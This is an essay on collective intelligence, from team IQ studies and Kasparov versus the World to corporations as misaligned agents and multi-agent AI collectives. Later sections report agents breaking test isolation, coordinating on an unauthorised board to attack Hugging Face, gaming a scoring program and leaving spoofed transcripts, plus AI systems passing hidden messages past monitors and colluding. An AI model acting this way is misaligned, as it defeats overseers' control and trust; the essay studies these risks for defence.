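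The pooled study is much larger than the earlier ones but not independent of them. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that it covered only studies by the same research team, about half of them published, and left out others that mostly disagree. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Their own experiment found two factors instead of one, though its sample was small, at 29 groups of students. Even some of the original researchers now favour a more complicated model. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, used a dataset of the same size, also from 22 studies, and found that a hierarchy of collective memory, attention and reasoning fitted best.

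Some small groups probably perform better than others across a range of tasks, partly because of how their members work together. But the collective intelligence factor describes differences between groups, so its existence would not show that groups outperform individuals. Experiments on teams of two to five people also provide little evidence about a city or a civilisation.

### Kasparov versus the World

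In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against anyone on the internet who wanted to take part. Microsoft sponsored the game and allowed a day for each move, and the World played whichever move won the most votes. Microsoft also set up a public forum and appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and about 50,000 voted at least once.

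Many of the World team's members were poor players. On one move, 2.4 per cent of votes were for illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got 10 per cent of the vote. Another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an earlier World team. Yet Kasparov needed 62 moves to win, often could not tell who was ahead, and said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career.

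Voting filtered out most of the bad moves. A chess position typically has about 30 legal moves, so if half the voters choose at random, they give each move less than 2 per cent of the total vote. If the other half divide equally between two sensible moves, each of those gets about 25 per cent, and one of them wins. This explains why the World avoided blunders, but not why it played better than its advisers. A team that switched between two advisers' plans might well have played worse than either adviser.

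Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who was the US women's champion, gave the team a common plan. Most of the other experts ignored the forum, but Krush searched it for good ideas and exchanged analysis with strong players elsewhere. She also published a tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each line, so that people did not waste time on lines already refuted. On move 10 she suggested a completely new move, which Kasparov later praised as an important contribution to chess. From then until move 50, the World played her recommendation every time. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began to send their ideas through her.

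The slow pace also reduced Kasparov's advantage. He could calculate and recall openings at the board better than anyone, but his opponents had a day to consult books, run chess programs and try out moves on a real board.

Kasparov thought his real opponent was Krush's management team, and that the public followed its lead. At least one voter remembered it similarly, and had stopped reading the other advisers by move 18. Krush disagreed and said that many people had contributed useful ideas. Either way, relatively few of the 50,000 voters can have contributed much analysis. The game is good evidence that a well-organised group can play better than its individual members, but it only weakly supports the idea that the group has to be enormous.

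The World still had no player as strong as Kasparov, who had expert advisers and computers of his own. Much of its discussion was public, so Kasparov could read its plans. He also thought the World had relied too heavily on computers at one point. The World's unbroken run of accepting Krush's recommendations ended at move 50, and the game turned decisively in Kasparov's favour after move 51. The World might have drawn if it had kept a common plan, or Kasparov may have been too good for it anyway.

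### Which tasks scale with numbers

Adding people to a group helps most when a job splits into separate parts, or when a good answer is easy to recognise. Processing tax returns meets the first condition, and looking for flaws in software largely meets both. Estimates also improve with more people, but a handful may provide most of the benefit if their errors are correlated. Adding people helps much less when each step depends on the one before. Corporate strategy scales badly because its parts have to fit together and it may take years to find out whether it was right.

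For some tasks, extra people are a disadvantage even if they never need to communicate. Each additional person who knows the recipe for a dangerous pathogen might leak it, just as each additional person with a weapon might misuse it.

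## Whether corporations and states are superintelligent agents

A company can outperform any of its employees without having goals of its own. People who compare companies or governments with a dangerous AI usually mean that these groups also pursue goals their members don't share. That can be true only if the group is an agent, with its own beliefs and goals that it acts on fairly consistently.

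### How a group can hold a view its members reject

*Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine judgements, argues that a random crowd of pedestrians is not an agent because it has no procedure for forming a joint belief. A court or an expert panel has one, such as a vote. But voting can give a group contradictory beliefs, even if every member's beliefs are consistent.

Suppose three people vote on p, on q, and on "p and q":

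| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority accepts each of two claims, but a majority also denies that both are true. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a breach-of-contract case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One of three judges accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each claim and derive the verdict from the results.

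The problem need not be rare. If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, it arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 per cent, because both premises win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members accept both.

A group can even hold a view that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each premise, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the company follows its votes on the premises, it will buy a guard that none of its owners wants to pay for.

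List and Pettit proved that a cleverer voting rule can't solve this. When a group has to judge connected propositions like those in the table, no procedure can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives all members equal weight.
- It decides every proposition by the same rule, looking only at members' views on that proposition.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

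A group that insists on consistency must therefore give up one of the other three. It could let a chief executive decide, for example, or vote only on premises. The majority views in the table contradict each other, so any consistent set of views must depart from the majority somewhere. The court could also keep its "not liable" verdict and overrule the majority on one of the premises.

The same difficulty arises over time. A political party might promise tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, then vote in September on whether to cut other spending. If it wants a consistent programme, it can't just go by its members' opinions in September, because its earlier promises limit its options. In later work, List and Pettit treat this kind of independence from members' current opinions as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right. That seems reasonable, but a group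 needs very little intelligence and no ambition to meet this standard, so a small-town planning committee could qualify.

### Firms, markets and prediction

Another way to identify a group agent is to look only at its behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent when its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. They start with a detailed causal model of the members, each with its own aim, and ask whether a simpler model with a single decision-maker faithfully represents the detailed one, including what happens when someone changes the circumstances.

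The main example is a common design for AI systems that learn by trial and error, which has two parts called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates most highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the actual reward, but the two together behave as if they did. A company might work similarly if its sales staff cared only about their bonuses and its accountants only about measuring profit correctly.

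This approach could make almost anything an agent. A stone, for example, never acts irrationally if its "goal" is indifference between all outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must change in some circumstances. They also apply the framework to voting rules, measuring how far each rule turns a set of voters into a single agent. On this measure, a group can be an agent to a greater or lesser degree.

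Markets are harder to classify. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, which is a sensible response, and Jørgensen and colleagues mention that people might intuitively regard buyers and sellers as one agent despite their different objectives. But a market has no procedure for forming a joint judgement, so the tin market cannot decide to stop trading tin the way a firm can decide to leave the business and sell its smelters. It seems best to say that a market may sometimes behave as if it had a goal, but cannot adopt one or give one up.

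This difference affects how outsiders can restrain firms and markets. A government can threaten or negotiate with a firm's directors, but it can change what a market does only by changing the rules or prices that all the traders face.

### Corporations as misaligned superintelligences

AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, argued that this had already happened to governments and corporations. In his view, people designed them to serve the common good but did so imperfectly, so they developed goals of their own. He thought they still served people to some extent, and that seven billion people could not feed themselves without them.

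Four years later, in *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) sounded more worried. Corporations gather resources and use them to buy better technology, which helps them gather more. A clerk could once ignore a company policy that seemed unkind, but that is much harder when the policy is built into software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company had grown huge without computers. He later added that the company had its own information technology, since schools taught clerks to write and calculate so uniformly that one could replace another.

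Hillis also argues from Ashby's law of requisite variety that no individual can control a corporation. He takes the law to require that a controller have as many possible states as the thing it controls, and a corporation has far more states than a person does. But the requirement applies only to the behaviour that the controller wants to regulate. For example, a court can order a factory to stop dumping mercury in a river without understanding the factory's pension scheme.

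In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. Whatever it sells, a company has to bring in revenue, or it will go bankrupt or a rival will take it over. Stross compared this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them. Companies may also change their surroundings to keep revenue coming in, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams.

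Stross reports that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 now, largely because companies take each other over. Being taken over isn't always a failure, since it can be very profitable for shareholders. Still, it is hard to see a company as an unstoppable survivor if it probably won't exist in 20 years.

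In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang (2017), argues that corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Their managers presumably have it, but he says capitalism does not reward them for using it. Chiang sees the same defect in an AI imagined by Elon Musk, which covers the Earth in strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. He concludes that technologists who fear such a machine are really imagining their own companies.

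The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that corporations and AI systems could both know what people value without caring about it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that. But he thought it absurd to use the resemblance as evidence against AI risk. Fusion power stations would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody concludes from the existence of stars that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, developed the theory of AI risk before Silicon Valley took an interest.

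Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mostly writing about capitalism. That is fair, but Chiang also said that technologists' fears did not reflect a real threat. His criticism of Google and Facebook could be correct without supporting that claim.

Corporations may also be less misaligned than their critics suggest. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said that people had, on average, become healthier and better at achieving their own goals since industrialisation produced modern corporations and nation states. Hillis answered that this depended on the balance of power, which technology might be shifting towards corporations. Both could be right, because a company that needs customers and workers has to offer them something, but may stop when it no longer needs them.

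States are probably more worrying than corporations. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that mostly obey the law, and argues that governments are more dangerous because they make the law. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own subjects, and no ordinary company has come close to that. The East India Company is a borderline case, but it had an army and collected taxes, much like a state.

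### Madison's constitution as a precedent

People who set up a government have to create something more powerful than themselves and prevent it from using that power against them. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* suggests that James Madison, a principal designer of the US constitution, in effect regarded large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified that their values would not match those of ordinary people. Madison did not use those terms, but in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) he wrote that the designers of a government must first enable it to control the people and then oblige it to control itself.

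Madison's solution, which does not depend on finding good rulers, is a constitution that limits each official's powers and sets institutions against each other. Congress passes laws, the president can veto them, and two-thirds of each house can override the veto. Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch out of ambition, so the design relies on the same motive that makes them dangerous. These checks slow government down, but Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, who wrote the chapter, consider the lower risk of tyranny worth the delay. For AI, they likewise recommend putting prevention of the worst outcomes ahead of building an ideal system.

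The US constitution has lasted more than two centuries. But slavery remained legal for its first 76 years, and enslaved people could not vote or hold any of the offices that were supposed to check each other. A balance of power mainly protects those who already have some power. Several Latin American countries adopted similar constitutions and still had military coups, so Madison's design can't be the whole explanation for American stability.

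The chapter lists other possible models, including Switzerland and post-war Japan. Japan is an odd choice if the aim is to learn how to restrain something stronger than oneself, because American officials drafted most of its constitution while their army occupied the country.

### How companies compare with a machine superintelligence

Yudkowsky compares companies with a superintelligent AI one property at a time in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Companies do best on work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than enter its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Kasparov's victory in his chess game against the World is a similar case. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually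 worse strategists than their smartest employee.

Companies are also fairly predictable. Their plans come from people, so other people can usually think of them too, whereas a superintelligent AI might use tactics no human has ever imagined. The main exception is a company whose researchers have discovered something outsiders don't know.

Yudkowsky judges beliefs by whether people can find predictable errors in them. Large companies' share prices pass this test reasonably well, but the companies' own beliefs do not. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suspects that the results would often embarrass overconfident managers.

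The equivalent test for strategy is whether people can find a better way for the agent to achieve its goals. A comment under the AI Impacts article uses chess programs as an example. Even a grandmaster should assume that a strong program's strange move is good, but nobody has the same confidence in a company's strange decisions.

Efficiency is relative, so a tenant without a lawyer might find a company's legal strategy unbeatable even if a rival's lawyers would find it clumsy. A reply to the comment suggests looking for cases where people set limits on an institution that later became efficient relative to them. Such cases would be much better evidence about AI than the average company is. Yudkowsky still seems right that no company is efficient relative to humanity in general.

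Self-improvement is more contentious. Arbital argues that companies show little interest in improving how they think, and cannot change the human brains that do most of the thinking. When they try to improve, they often just create more bureaucracy. Defenders of the analogy reply that organisations improve their thinking all the time by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research, so the size of the human brain does not limit them.

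Organisations improve themselves, but so far this has not led to runaway growth in their abilities. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee shrank as the number of employees grew. However, Yudkowsky's argument depends on people doing nearly all of a company's thinking. A company that gives its research to AI systems can retrain or redesign them, and in this respect it becomes more like a machine superintelligence.

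A company also thinks no faster than its employees, while an AI might think much faster than any human. Suppose the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next one, and its system thinks a hundred times faster than a person. The system would have the equivalent of nearly 17 years of human thinking time before the rival project reached the same point.

Finally, a company's members do not all want the same thing. If murdering a rival's chief executive would increase profits, the people who arranged it would risk prison while the shareholders got most of the money. Directors and employees would also refuse a plan that would kill them. An AI, by contrast, could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly and had no private interests. But human employees are only a partial safeguard. Tobacco companies employed ordinary people and still did enormous harm, perhaps because the victims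 were strangers and the damage took decades.

Yudkowsky's article is about corporations, but most of it applies to states too. A government is no faster than its officials, and voters can often identify better policies than the ones it adopts. The main difference is that states are harder to restrain. A company is subject to courts and police it does not control, while no higher authority can reliably enforce rules on the most powerful states.

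Many corporations and states are therefore agents, at least roughly. They are superhuman at some kinds of work, but their judgement about strategy is fairly ordinary. Because their abilities are so limited, their record doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a corporation.

### What institutions can teach about restraint

People have a lot of experience restraining organisations that are stronger than any individual. AI Impacts asks whether these methods work only by keeping the organisation less capable, or whether some remain effective as it becomes more intelligent. A promising example of the second kind is the US constitution's rule that Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could never defeat the army in battle, but the army's money runs out unless Congress votes for more.

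Employers can also choose whom to hire, inspect how the work is done, limit what the worker may do, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Foresight Institute describes these methods in general terms. One method can make up for another's weakness, so a combination may be strong even if each part is easy to defeat. Some of these methods could work better on AI than on people. A laboratory can test thousands of copies of an AI system before giving it a job, although the results will be misleading if the system recognises the tests and behaves differently.

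Most of these safeguards also rely on the people inside the institution. An accountant may refuse to falsify the books, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. People are fairly bad at hiding their motives, and Miller and his co-authors think much of civilisation's stability depends on this. They describe a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. It could discuss the weather, so when asked for investment advice it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI system interpreted this as a warning, but human observers would have found the remark cryptic. If AI systems can pass messages like this, having them monitor each other may work less well than having Congress monitor the president.

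Physical barriers are also less useful. AI Impacts notes that fences and borders are unlikely to control the spread of software as reliably as they hold back people.

Experience with institutions is probably most relevant to AI systems that are about as fast and capable as their overseers and still need people to supply electricity and repair hardware. Armies and companies have always needed people for nearly everything they did, so their history can't show how well a budget limit would work on an agent that could provide for itself.

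## Collectives made of AI systems

Many limits on human groups arise because a person takes decades to train, can follow only a few conversations at once and cannot copy a skill into someone else's head. Software has none of these constraints, so an AI collective (many AI systems, or many copies of one system, working on related tasks) might grow far beyond the size at which human organisations become unmanageable. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor checks on one another.

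### Copying, communication and speed

An AI developer can copy a system that has become expert in tax, whereas a company that wants a second human expert has to find or train one. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy has everything the original learned on the job as well as its program. Copies that run the same model can also pool what they learn later by exchanging parameter updates from training, so that one copy's practice improves them all.

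Faster communication lets a team grow larger before adding members reduces its output. In the earlier example, where everyone works 40 hours a week and spends an hour with each colleague, output peaks at about 20 people. If each exchange took a minute, output would peak at about 1,200 members, who would do roughly 24,000 hours of useful work a week. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so a huge organisation might need few layers of management.

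Speed helps with work that cannot be split among many systems. A system running a hundred times faster can do ten days of sequential thinking in 2.4 hours, but it cannot shorten the time spent waiting for bacteria to grow.

The number of copies could also rise very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and programs become three times more efficient. Together, these give growth of about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten. After a decade at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies, more than the human population, for every one they can run today. However, developers may use much of the extra computing for larger models instead, and the trend may not last.

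### Shared blind spots

Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of the flaws in a piece of software. Adding an equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent reduces this to 1 per cent. But if the model can never detect half of the flaws it misses, two copies of it together miss about 5.3 per cent, and a thousand copies still miss 5 per cent. Copies do not behave identically, because models usually choose their words partly at random and developers can give them different instructions. This variation helps catch flaws the model misses occasionally, but not those it always misses.

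Using different models helps less than one might expect. The nine models in Kohli's study were equivalent to only about two independent votes, perhaps because developers train their models on much the same text.

Copies are also likely to share goals. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, count this as an advantage, since copies of one model have less reason to work against each other. It is a serious disadvantage if the shared goal is bad. A human conspiracy always risks recruiting someone who will go to the police, but if a model would join a conspiracy, its copies can fill every position, which makes the model a single point of failure however many copies are running.

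### General ability from a patchwork

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do any mental task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues propose an alternative, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser.

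One of their examples is a financial report that no single agent could produce. A coordinating agent asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then combines the results. The authors expect such networks to grow partly because the best models cost more than most tasks are worth, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists. Common communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire each other.

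Under their proposal, a network would count as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved problems that none of its members could solve alone, across enough fields to be called general. Because there might be no obvious point at which this happens, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks that teams of agents can do and watching for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The change could be sudden if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks, and it would come later if connecting agents remained expensive.

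People could also be members of the network, which makes the test harder to apply because almost any team with a clever enough human in it would pass. Tomašev and colleagues would still count, in a weaker sense, a network that hired people for narrow jobs, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

The clearest refutation would be a single model that reached general ability before any network did. That looks more likely than it did in 2025, when the paper noted that most models failed at software tasks that take people more than about three hours. As individual models improve, they leave fewer gaps in ability for a network to fill.

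*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of how coordination might begin. In the model, pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go first or defer. They average 4 points each if they take opposite roles, but only 2.5 without a way to settle who does what. Roles start to reinforce themselves when the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long agents' identities last, how well agents process information, how clearly they can read each other's status, and how strong the conventions about roles are. A platform could in principle prevent this by reducing any of the four, and patterns among the agents would show which roles were about to form.

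Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent, unforgeable identity, so that overseers can trace harm to the agent's owner. But in Puelma Touzel's model, lasting identities are one of the factors that make coordination grow rapidly, so a measure that makes agents easier to police could also make them better at organising themselves. Accountability may well be worth that risk, and a theory about roles in a simple game is far from a theory of general intelligence.

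### From human-level systems to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues start with AI systems that are already about as capable as a typical person. They describe four ways to get from there to superintelligence: larger models, new methods, AI that improves AI, and collectives. A collective might be a fully automated corporation with a clear chain of command, or a market in which agents respond to prices without anyone planning the result.

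The multi-agent pathway matters most if individual models stop improving, because developers could still use additional computing power to run more of them. Genewein and colleagues think that large enough groups of human-level systems would probably be superhuman at least in the quantity of work they could do. They leave open whether that would extend to most kinds of research and development or only to a fairly narrow set of tasks.

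They list questions that experiments could answer, including how a collective's ability grows with the number of copies and whether a given amount of computing achieves more with extra copies or with one larger model. If the gains from adding copies levelled off early for most tasks, or a larger model nearly always did better, this pathway would look unpromising.

Today's AI collectives give some reason for doubt. Genewein and colleagues say that these collectives often gain from working in parallel, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions. Human groups gained a great deal from real specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. AI agents don't need food, so they lack this reason to specialise.

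### A crowd with nothing to do together

Moltbook, the social network of two million AI agents, failed the best-member test by a wide margin. Li and colleagues posted tasks on the network from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Working alone, the models GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly. On Moltbook, a correct answer appeared in the comments for 0.19 per cent of the questions, or about four of them, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

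Commenters gave at least one correct answer on four of the 35 questions that attracted comments, while the two models working alone got five and seven right. That difference is too small to mean much. In another run reported in the same paper, GPT-5.2 answered only three of those 35 questions correctly. The discussions were also of little use as hints. When the researchers removed explicit answers and showed the remaining comments to nine models, three improved, five got worse and one scored the same.

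In one of the easier tasks, the facts needed for a school arithmetic problem were scattered across several comments. Ninety-three of 103 such posts got no reply, but 11 of the 12 agents that attempted an answer got it right. In another, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next number. They ignored 35 of the 50 posts, and only 6 of their 17 replies continued the count correctly.

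Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence. This seems right, but their test shows little about what a team of AI agents could do with a shared task. Moltbook's members had no particular reason to help, and two million people might not answer a stranger's exam questions either.

### Which failures rules can repair

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) uses puzzles to test when a group of agents needs better rules and when it needs a better model. One puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, and no single card was enough to solve it. Under the rules, each agent had to write down its clues, each entry was checked against the card it came from, and the valid entries went into a shared table.

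Accuracy depended on how many clues the group had. Three agents holding two cards each were right 26 per cent of the time, three holding four each were right 96 per cent of the time, and four holding all 16 cards between them were always right. With these rules, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion by 58 percentage points. Both systems made the same number of model calls, but the larger model did not receive all the clues.

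In another puzzle, several reports repeated the same misleading clue to test the effect of correlated errors. Voting, repeated attempts and open debate all preserved the error because they counted repetition as evidence. When the rules required checking claims against the original records, the small model beat the large one by 68 points.

Han also simulated agents that could gain by submitting false reports. Inspecting 10 per cent of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent, a bigger improvement than giving the agents somewhat better information. When inspectors could not tell whether a report was false, punishment made no difference, however severe. This result almost follows from the set-up, but it is easy to overlook when writing rules with severe penalties.

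Stronger models sometimes didn't need the rules. In three tests, well-designed rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than deliberately broken ones, because the model could work out the same information from the raw material. DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited a great deal. The evidence on dishonesty is also weaker than it appears. The results on inspection come from a simulation, because the real language models Han used as reporters never lied in 2,400 decisions.

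### When more agents help

Fan and colleagues, who want teams compared with a single agent on the same computing budget, express the result as a "collaboration gain":

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the team's performance, and Φ_S is the best a single agent can do with the same total budget. If a team solves 60 per cent of a set of problems and an agent alone on a smaller budget solves 40 per cent, the team looks 50 per cent better. But if the single agent would also solve 60 per cent with the team's budget, Γ is 1 and collaboration has added nothing.

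The most systematic comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks. It covered four kinds of team and three model families, and kept tools, instructions and computing the same. Coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. The overhead of teamwork seemed to hurt performance on tasks that required many tools, and teams without a central checker tended to pass errors on.

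Those tests did not involve a user, but most assistants serve one. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for such agents, anyone proposing a team should have to show that it helps. Together, these studies suggest that better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks. But developers will also attempt harder tasks, where no single agent does well and a team can add more.

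### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. About 10,000 agents worked on it largely by themselves for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*. They produced 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), or about 13 million each, according to an OpenAI figure cited in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. The agents spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

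That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent a century of running day and night. Using many agents clearly made the work faster. It is harder to say whether they also accomplished something together that one agent could not have done with the same budget, because that would require comparing them with a single-agent run of similar size.

The strength of the model probably mattered at least as much. Suppose each agent searches independently for one crucial idea. If a weak model has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, 10,000 agents succeed about 1 per cent of the time. If a stronger model has a one-in-10,000 chance, they succeed about 63 per cent of the time. Large numbers of agents are most useful when each has a realistic chance of success. Shared blind spots make the extra agents less useful than this calculation implies. OpenAI used a new internal model that it called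 "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and spent millions of dollars on the effort.

The agents also had human help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them, and Scientific American traces some of the groundwork to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, says OpenAI had heard about Buckmaster's unpublished work on the problem before the run. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

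The project also had an unusually good way to settle disagreements, because a proof checker does not make the same mistakes as a language model and rejects an invalid step even if 10,000 agents find it convincing. Medicine and corporate strategy have no comparable check, so the same agents could easily agree on a mistake in those fields.

### Agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the ability of many AI agents to find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation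 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then worked for days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to METR figures given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

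The agents in this incident found a way to talk to one another although the test was designed to keep them apart, whereas the two million agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another on a site built for conversation. The agents in the test had a similar task and could all benefit from the same discovery. Agents with a common purpose may need much less organising than the Moltbook results suggest.

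A comment under the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Around 500 of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack, for whatever reason, but the others went ahead.

### AI systems as checks on one another

The simplest way to use AI systems as checks is to require several of them to agree. As in the earlier example of joint control, three agents that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of approving a bad action would all approve it only one time in a million. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents can see each other's decisions and that each copies a bad approval 90 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one approves a bad action independently is about 3 per cent, and the chance that the other two then copy it is 81 per cent. A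 bad action therefore gets through about 2.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 1 per cent for a single agent. Real agents may copy each other much less, but designers should not assume that agents are independent without measuring it.

A group of agents can also fail without any of them breaking a rule. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that systems that behave well separately can drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They cite market experiments in which AI agents divided up products or competed less without being told to. Testing each agent separately before deployment would not reveal this collusion.

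Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in collectives because overseers can log, charge for or halt transactions between agents, which may be easier than understanding what goes on inside one very capable system. They propose several layers of defence, including limits on what agents can reach, inspections by independent people and automatic halts when activity looks abnormal. They acknowledge that these layers form a strong defence only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

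The July incident shows how hard that can be. The isolation failed, and 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so some of the records overseers would have relied on were false. A monitor built from the same model might also have found the agents' reasons persuasive. It seems safer to use monitors from different developers and keep them from seeing one another's verdicts. The monitors should also check claims against evidence the monitored agents cannot alter.

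Even then, somebody needs a reliable way to recognise a bad action. Han's inspections worked because inspectors could compare a report with the facts, and the Navier–Stokes project had a proof checker. No program can certify that unfamiliar genetic material is harmless the way Lean can certify a proof. People could review the most important decisions, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a large collective might produce far more of them than people could read.

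## The argument that civilisation is already a superintelligence

Most proposals for making AI systems check one another involve new rules and new inspectors. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think people should mainly extend the arrangements they already have. Their argument has four steps:

1. Civilisation combines its members' intelligence into a far greater ability to solve problems.
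2. Its members increasingly deal with one another by voluntary exchange, which leaves each party better off by its own standards.
3. Civilisation is therefore a superintelligence broadly aligned with human interests.
4. People should therefore bring new intelligences into civilisation's framework and not set one of them over it.

A thought experiment from Miller and Drexler's 1988 paper illustrates how a civilisation can be intelligent. Someone puts a system in a box, passes problems and rewards through a window, and sees which problems the system solves. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box with an intelligent person in it solves more, and a box containing an industrial civilisation solves vastly more.

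Civilisation clearly passes this test, although the test only compares it with a person or a pond, not with a rival AI. But in the real civilisation, the problems come from its own members rather than from someone outside, and members who can offer larger rewards get more of their problems solved. A cure for baldness, with millions of paying customers, is therefore likely to get more work than a cure for a disease of poor villages, which may have hardly any.

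The claim about exchange rests on what economists call a Pareto-preferred change, one where at least one person prefers the result and nobody prefers things as they were. Suppose Alice would sell her bicycle for anything over $50 and Bob would pay up to $100. If they agree on $75, each is $25 better off. If Bob stole the bicycle, he would gain $100 and Alice would lose only $50, but she would fight him for it. Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual* rejects maximising total benefit as a goal because the losers have reason to resist and the winners know it.

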